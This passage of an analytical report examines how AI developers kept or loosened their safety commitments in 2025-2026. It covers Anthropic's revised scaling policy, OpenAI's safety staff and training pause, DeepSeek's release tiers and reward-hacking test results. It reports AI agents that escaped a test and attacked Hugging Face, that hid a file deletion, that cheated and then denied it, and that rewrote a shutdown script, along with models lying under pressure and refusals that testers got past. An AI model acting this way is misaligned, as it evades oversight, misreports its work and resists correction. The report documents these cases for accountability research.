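One early signatory, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent. Two of its founders and most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024. Their departure may have weakened the company's commitment, but Inflection also stopped competing at the frontier and so had less to report.

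The researchers gave a company a point if they found relevant evidence that it had published, and a zero if they found none. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92 per cent, partly because those that made neither got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which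 also helps to promote them.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI scored highest but did not get the point for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection got.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic first made large changes to its policy in October 2024. The revised policy still included the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

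The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for AI developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development and publish what it finds. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or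 chemical weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendations.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the company has removed a significant amount from the public version. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year.

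Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to skip a precaution.

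Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gave up the promise even though it admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons on its website. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and some of the security it might need at higher levels was more than any single company could provide.

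To its credit, the company said openly that it could not keep its old promise, when it could have kept it on paper by defining the higher levels leniently. It also argued that the policy had partly worked, because the need to comply had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the stricter protections in May 2025.

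Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now expect it to make an effort on safety, but not one that would interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. That is true, but revising a test is different from making a promise depend on competitors. If Anthropic had meant the promise to be conditional, it could have said so in 2023.

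The NIH also loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines openly and within three years, but it did so as experience made the danger look smaller, whereas Anthropic relaxed its promise when it had become less able to rule out danger.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reserved similar freedom. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards,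 and the 2026 version made that exception the general rule.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February, as many as in the policy's first two and a half years. Frequent revisions make it harder for staff and outsiders to hold the company to any particular version, though they don't necessarily weaken the rules.

### OpenAI's safety staff

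OpenAI has kept its founder but repeatedly lost or reorganised the people responsible for safety. It broke up Sutskever and Leike's team in 2024. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company also dismantled its mission alignment team, whose task was to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

That July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, who had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. OpenAI has had three heads of safety systems in about two years, while directors of Naval Reactors have stayed an average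 of seven years.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether these leaders and their staff still form a team.

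Microsoft made a similar change when it broke up its central security group in 2014, and former employees said the company then put product launches ahead of security in Azure. OpenAI's arrangement is too new to judge, and its success will depend on whether Jain's staff can stop a launch that research leaders want.

By mid-August OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, as well as Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Bakalar had stayed for less than a year.

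David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained why he left in an October essay for The Atlantic. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this was no longer good enough. In his view, OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

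According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures may well help, but they do not address Robinson's main complaint, the pace of launches.

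It is hard to know how much these departures reflect OpenAI's culture. Nobody has published the turnover rate of its safety staff, or compared it with that of other staff or other companies. People also leave for better pay or to start companies, and those who leave in protest are more likely to write about it. But the changes in who runs safety are documented.

Anthropic has lost safety-minded staff too. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher named Marks resigned in September 2026 and said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic had used a similar fear to justify withdrawing its promise to pause.

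### Pauses, limits and a cancelled launch

The leading companies have also made decisions that required some sacrifice. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best known, but only part of it clearly followed from the company's framework. The framework did call for the safeguards that OpenAI imposed on Astra on 7 August, when it paused work that didn't meet them.

The two-week halt that OpenAI announced on 18 August was broader, covering reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI attributed its slowdown partly to Astra and partly to an incident in July, when its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

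The halt was therefore at least partly OpenAI's own choice. That makes it better evidence of the company's priorities than obedience to a rule would be, but OpenAI could choose differently next time. The halt also came after an accident. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. This fits Robinson's description of a company that learns by trial and error.

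The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, because investors were reportedly disappointed that its revenue had grown only 18 per cent from the first quarter to the second, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman said the pause would affect later models and not the next release. Some commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or a way to explain a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not rule this out.

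Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, nonetheless called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, staff who threaten to leave can still influence the company.

On 1 September, before Astra's broad release, OpenAI also said it would initially reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. It warned other customers that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

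Around the start of October, OpenAI called off the launch of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is probably stronger evidence than the August pause, because a safety framework is supposed to provide tests that can stop a launch.

That August, Anthropic took a different position, arguing in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two companies in public. But a company with better safeguards has less need to pause, so the difference in their positions does not show which was more careful.

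Earlier in the year, around the time it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused on safety grounds to do what the US Defense Department wanted. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of freedom.

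In the same few weeks, Anthropic weakened one safety commitment and lost business by keeping another. Its founders may care more about some dangers than others, or find it easier to refuse a customer than to stop building models. The episode also supports Anthropic's argument about competitors, since the department got what it wanted elsewhere after Anthropic refused.

Some of the restraint in 2026 may not have been voluntary. Both companies faced a federal review process that was officially voluntary, but its details were not public. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that investors and executives complained in June about ad hoc government decisions over access to frontier models. However, OpenAI seems to have made its own decision to delay Astra, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official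 saying the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

### Employees' fears in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

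OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report suggests that concern about safety has survived among staff, perhaps more strongly than among the executives who set the schedule, though it does not show how many employees hold these views. Schein thought that different groups in an organisation could hold different assumptions of this kind. But executives may share this concern and continue anyway. In 2026, Amodei and Altman both publicly supported slowing the industry down, while their companies went on developing more capable models.

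Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to its own decisions. In August it had no plans to release Model 2, which did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release, so the decision is weak evidence of caution. Employees were already using the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have prevented it.

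## What second-tier and open-weight AI developers have adopted

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so releasing a model is a bigger step for it than for OpenAI or Anthropic. At least seven Chinese developers now make capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report. The best known is DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou. It did not appear to have tested the safety of its V3.2 model before releasing it in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will and won't release weights.

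As with the leading companies, a published policy is weaker evidence of a developer's habits than outside tests or decisions that require a sacrifice. Among second-tier developers, these three kinds of evidence often conflict. Moonshot, another Chinese company, had no safety framework in METR's late-2025 comparison, yet it deliberately made a model worse at hacking. xAI had a framework with a clear limit but released a model that exceeded it.

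### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. The stated aim is to identify, measure and reduce "systemic risks" throughout a model's life, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). The policy covers four of these risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (deceiving or persuading people on a large scale), and loss of control (people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model).

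In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). They ask the second question because DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

The answer to the third question depends on how people get the model. DeepSeek can filter requests and answers when people use its models through its website or programming interface. It also publishes weights, mostly under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, but the download does not include the filters. The policy therefore requires separate approval for each channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model that DeepSeek considers safe enough to run on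 its own servers may still not qualify for download. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the filters off.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest available open-weight model and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. It makes these comparisons separately for each risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so it could hold back an otherwise mediocre model that is very good at hacking.

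| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with that model or above it, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, completed tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
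| L3 | At the frontier or above it | Approval by the committee, and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin |

A red line is a limit beyond which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model would be L1 if it scored 55, L2 if it scored 70, and L3 if it scored 85. The model that scored 70 would drop to L1 if a competitor released a stronger open-weight model first.

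For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release. A filter on its own servers has no effect on a downloaded copy. Its assessors must also record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the release adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. Including cumulative risk is sensible because several releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

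Testing a model without filters shows how it behaves when first downloaded. A downloader can also retrain it, a risk Thinking Machines had tested for with Inkling.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. People who launch products will therefore help decide whether a launch is safe. DeepSeek partly offsets this by requiring the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them.

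Outsiders will be able to check some of this because each new DeepSeek model will come with a document that confirms the assessment took place, summarises the results and gives the reasons for release. But the tests depend on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin.

DeepSeek had adopted a norm, but the policy was only two days old on 5 December, too new to show whether the company would follow it. 刘 doubted that companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. The first good evidence will come when a DeepSeek model reaches L2 or L3 and the company has to decide whether to withhold the weights.

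### Other developers' policies and precautions

DeepSeek could take its red lines from a Chinese framework instead of an American competitor. Its policy refers to categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version, from July 2025, set red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. A Chinese company can use the framework as a template even if nobody on its staff has worked for the pioneers.

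The Seoul summit had less effect on companies outside the leading group. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks there, and four more joined them later. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published one by December 2025. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other American giants, these were Cohere, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The eight without a framework included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments but has now published a framework.

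Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, have taken a different kind of precaution. In November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). Tencent deserves credit for testing early enough for the results to affect the release. DeepSeek also paid for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro model, but the assessment came out more than three months after the version it covered.

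Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported. In early December it released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode. Keeping the flagship's weights private limits what outsiders can do with the model. But Alibaba sells access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to keep them private whether or not it was worried about safety.

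### Moonshot's weaker hacker and xAI's honesty limit

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of its size. It also said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as fears grew that more autonomous AI would lead to more hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking than anything the company had released before.

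Moonshot's sacrifice was small. Its product became less useful to some honest customers, since companies that defend their own systems also want a model that can find and exploit flaws. But Moonshot kept its place in the market. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the Progress Index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

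The removal may also be partly reversible. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later training, the base still contains whatever it learned about hacking earlier. Someone with the weights and a good collection of attack code could probably train some of the lost skill back in. Maier nonetheless called Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a product launch. He also noted that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights on 4 November.

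xAI made the opposite choice in 2025. Its first draft framework, that February, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline set at Seoul, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It contained an unusually clear rule, based on a test called MASK. The test first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to state something else. Under xAI's rule, the company could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time.

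A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on MASK. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Programmers rarely ask a coding tool for the kind of statement that MASK tests, so this reasoning has some merit. But a coding agent acts on its own and then reports what it has done, and a person who relies on a false report may not find the fault until much later. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with such agents. Even if xAI was right about coding models, it had written the rule a week earlier and could have included an exception.

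xAI's next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a rate of lying.) That may show that the limit influenced training, or that the company trained the model until it passed. A pass by one percentage point is weak evidence of honesty either way.

Outsiders can see when a company breaks a clear limit. OpenAI's framework left more room for interpretation in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Critics thought the rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, which OpenAI had not fully put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. There was no outside body to settle the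 dispute, and the model stayed on sale. xAI's breach was easier to prove, partly because its rule was clearer.

### How often the models cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that allow a more direct comparison. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

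Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Testers ran each variant five times because an agent's behavior can change between attempts.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
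|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rest of the table complicates the pattern these results suggest, in which models behave worse the further their developers are from the pioneers.

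But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst of all. Google published its first safety framework years before DeepSeek did, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Flash. These two Google models differed far more than the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did. A company's place in the race, its founders and its safety framework don't determine how a particular model behaves. Much of that depends on training, and a company may take more care over its flagship than over a cheaper, more widely used model. Openness doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two worst models were both closed.

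A low cheating score does not guarantee that a model won't cheat. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is an extreme case of reward hacking. OpenAI's best models now cheat less than anyone else's, perhaps partly because the embarrassing incident gave the company a reason to work on the problem. Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cyber tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

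Moonshot limited what strangers could do with its model, but its results suggest that this did little to make its models work more honestly for their own users. One good decision isn't enough to judge a company by, because a developer can be careful about preventing misuse and still neglect honesty.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

There is more outside evidence about DeepSeek than about most other Chinese developers, and it comes from testers with very different loyalties. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre works for a government that sees China as a rival, and the model is now old.

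DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. But Concordia is a consultancy that may want more work of this kind, and it had helped write the framework that DeepSeek's policy draws on. Concordia still published several findings unfavorable to DeepSeek.

Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version. But when its testers adapted their attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters restored 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain for biological risks. According to Stan, FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test. The two groups are from different countries, and DeepSeek paid one of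 them.

V4 Pro also sometimes resisted being switched off. Without filters, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with filters on. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it might behave better or worse outside one.

The assessment also shows a weakness in DeepSeek's new policy, which is that its tiers mainly catch unusually capable models. Concordia found V4 Pro's capabilities less dangerous than those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it examined. If DeepSeek's own testers agreed, the model would be L1 throughout, and the company could publish it under its standard procedure without asking the ethics committee. Only the standard assessment, where DeepSeek has the most discretion, could catch a model of ordinary ability that tries to avoid being switched off.

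The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

Grades on the index depend on transparency, governance and written frameworks as well as research and testing, so DeepSeek's December policy may raise its next grade even if its models behave as before. The summer results are more useful as evidence that nationality is a poor explanation for failing grades, since an American, a Chinese and a European company all failed.

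### Why these developers adopted safety measures

Conviction is the hardest reason to confirm from outside. Moonshot's decision is the best evidence for it, because the company gave up some performance when it could have published the stronger version. DeepSeek went in one year from no apparent testing to an outside assessment that it could not veto, which also suggests that somebody there takes safety seriously. But both companies were getting close to the frontier at the time, and a more dangerous model would also worry a company because of liability and politics.

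Imitation clearly played a part. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese firms' promises as converging with Western ones. DeepSeek's tiers, red lines and release documents have close counterparts in American frameworks. DeepSeek published the policy two days after OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that they would slow down to work on security and alignment, according to 程. A policy of this kind would take more than two days to write, but DeepSeek could have chosen that week to publish it.

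Chinese state policy may explain more of the detail. Rules in force since December 2023 require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, the same minimum size as DeepSeek's committee. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. If so, Chinese companies catching up with the United States have reason to expect stricter rules.

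Beijing has so far left open-weight models largely alone. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that it would force developers to close their models, but open releases have continued (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had helped these models substantially but might not last. DeepSeek's policy begins by defending open weights. The company may want to show that it can be trusted to decide for itself, like the biotechnology firms that followed the recombinant DNA guidelines while Congress considered a law.

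Some of the wording comes from European law. "Systemic risk" is the term used in the European Union's AI Act, and Concordia also used it in the title of its assessment. The EU's code of practice for developers names almost the same four risks as DeepSeek does. These similarities suggest that DeepSeek wanted a document European regulators would recognise. However, Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, so being subject to European law has not been enough to make a company do well.

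Foreign customers seem to have been a weaker influence. Many businesses outside China were already using its open-weight models before DeepSeek's policy, though some may need evidence of safety before they can use one in a bank or a hospital. By the end of November, Chinese models had led a weekly ranking of usage for 31 weeks in a row, the business news service Yicai reported. ChinaTechNews also expects that organisations covered by the AI Act may still have to run their own tests, since DeepSeek will not publish all of its analysis.

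DeepSeek most likely adopted its policy because it wanted to keep publishing weights and saw that regulators in two places might object. That motive is less admirable than conviction but may last longer, because it would survive a change of leadership as long as the regulators stayed interested. Moonshot's restraint depends more on the people who chose it. No known rule required the company to weaken K3.1 Pro or would stop it from putting the hacking material back into its next model.

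## What changes as more developers reach the frontier

As more developers gain a dangerous capability, safety depends more on the least careful of them. Good safety habits at most AI developers may not be enough if a single careless release can do widespread damage. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least restricted AI model available, just as a buyer refused by one gene synthesis firm can try another outside the consortium.

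### The chance that at least one developer slips

Suppose n developers can each build a model with a particular dangerous capability, and each has a probability p of releasing it unsafely. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If four careful developers each have a 5 per cent risk, their combined risk is about 19 per cent. If eight less careful developers join them, with a 20 per cent risk each, the combined risk rises to about 86 per cent. Even if the first four then cut their risk to zero, it would fall only to 83 per cent. To keep the combined risk for all twelve below 10 per cent, each would need a risk under 0.9 per cent, less than a fifth of the careful developers' 5 per cent.

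These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Twelve developers is a plausible number, though. Meinhardt and Nong counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models in December 2025.

The total depends heavily on the assumption that developers fail independently. Suppose instead that the eight newcomers rely on the same safety test, which has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger, so they all fail together or not at all. The total then drops from 86 to 35 per cent, but a failure would mean eight dangerous releases at once. Other shared causes, such as a price war, could raise every developer's risk in the same year.

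Developers also differ in what they can build. If only two of the eight newcomers could produce the dangerous capability, the total risk would be 48 per cent. If later safeguards prevented serious harm after half of all unsafe releases, the chance of a harmful one would be 61 per cent. Either adjustment lowers the risk substantially but leaves it well above the 19 per cent that the first four developers posed alone.

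### How much time a leader's restraint buys

Later developers take time to catch up, which gives everyone else some warning. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well as a given open-weight model to the day that model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

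Other estimates are mostly longer. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not.

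In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Its testers gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

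A leader that holds back a dangerous capability can delay its spread by roughly the length of its lead over developers that publish their models. Suppose a company builds a model in January that is very good at hacking and keeps it private. If a developer five months behind publishes the weights of whatever it builds, anyone can download a model with the same ability in June. The leader's caution protects people until then, but afterward it prevents only the misuse of the leader's own model.

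The real delay could be longer or shorter. These measures all cover only publicly available closed models, so a company with a stronger private model has a longer lead than they show. Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and some train their models on the leaders' outputs, so a leader that releases less may slow them down. But a leader that stops training loses some of its lead if the others continue. A two-week halt like OpenAI's in August 2026 would use up about 15 per cent of a 93-day lead, which seems a small sacrifice for better monitoring.

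Once an open-weight developer catches up and releases its model, nobody can undo the release, because other people have copied the weights to their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, fits on a USB stick.

Safeguards trained into the model give little protection. AISI's testers found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A model can also become more dangerous after its release if someone finds a better way to use it, so a developer that judged it safe at release may be proved wrong a year later.

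### How relative thresholds can ratchet

As more developers reach the frontier, they can also weaken one another's safety rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework took competitors' models into account when judging the risk of their own. Meta's framework, for example, set thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model would no longer meet the threshold once a competitor's model could enable the same threat.

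There is a good argument for comparing a new model with those already available, because withholding it achieves little if people can already do the same things cheaply with another one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for models that exceed it. This saves small developers a lot of money. But because the frontier advances, a model well below it may still be more dangerous than any that existed a year earlier.

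The danger is easiest to see over several releases. Suppose testers score how much each model could help an attacker, and the strongest model anyone can download scores 50. Most developers have promised to publish only models that score within five points of the strongest one already out, but one developer has made no such promise.

| Round | Strongest model already out | New model | Does the relative rule allow it? | Does a fixed limit of 67 allow it? |
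|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | Its developer follows no rule | Its developer follows no rule |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 65 | 70 | Yes | No |

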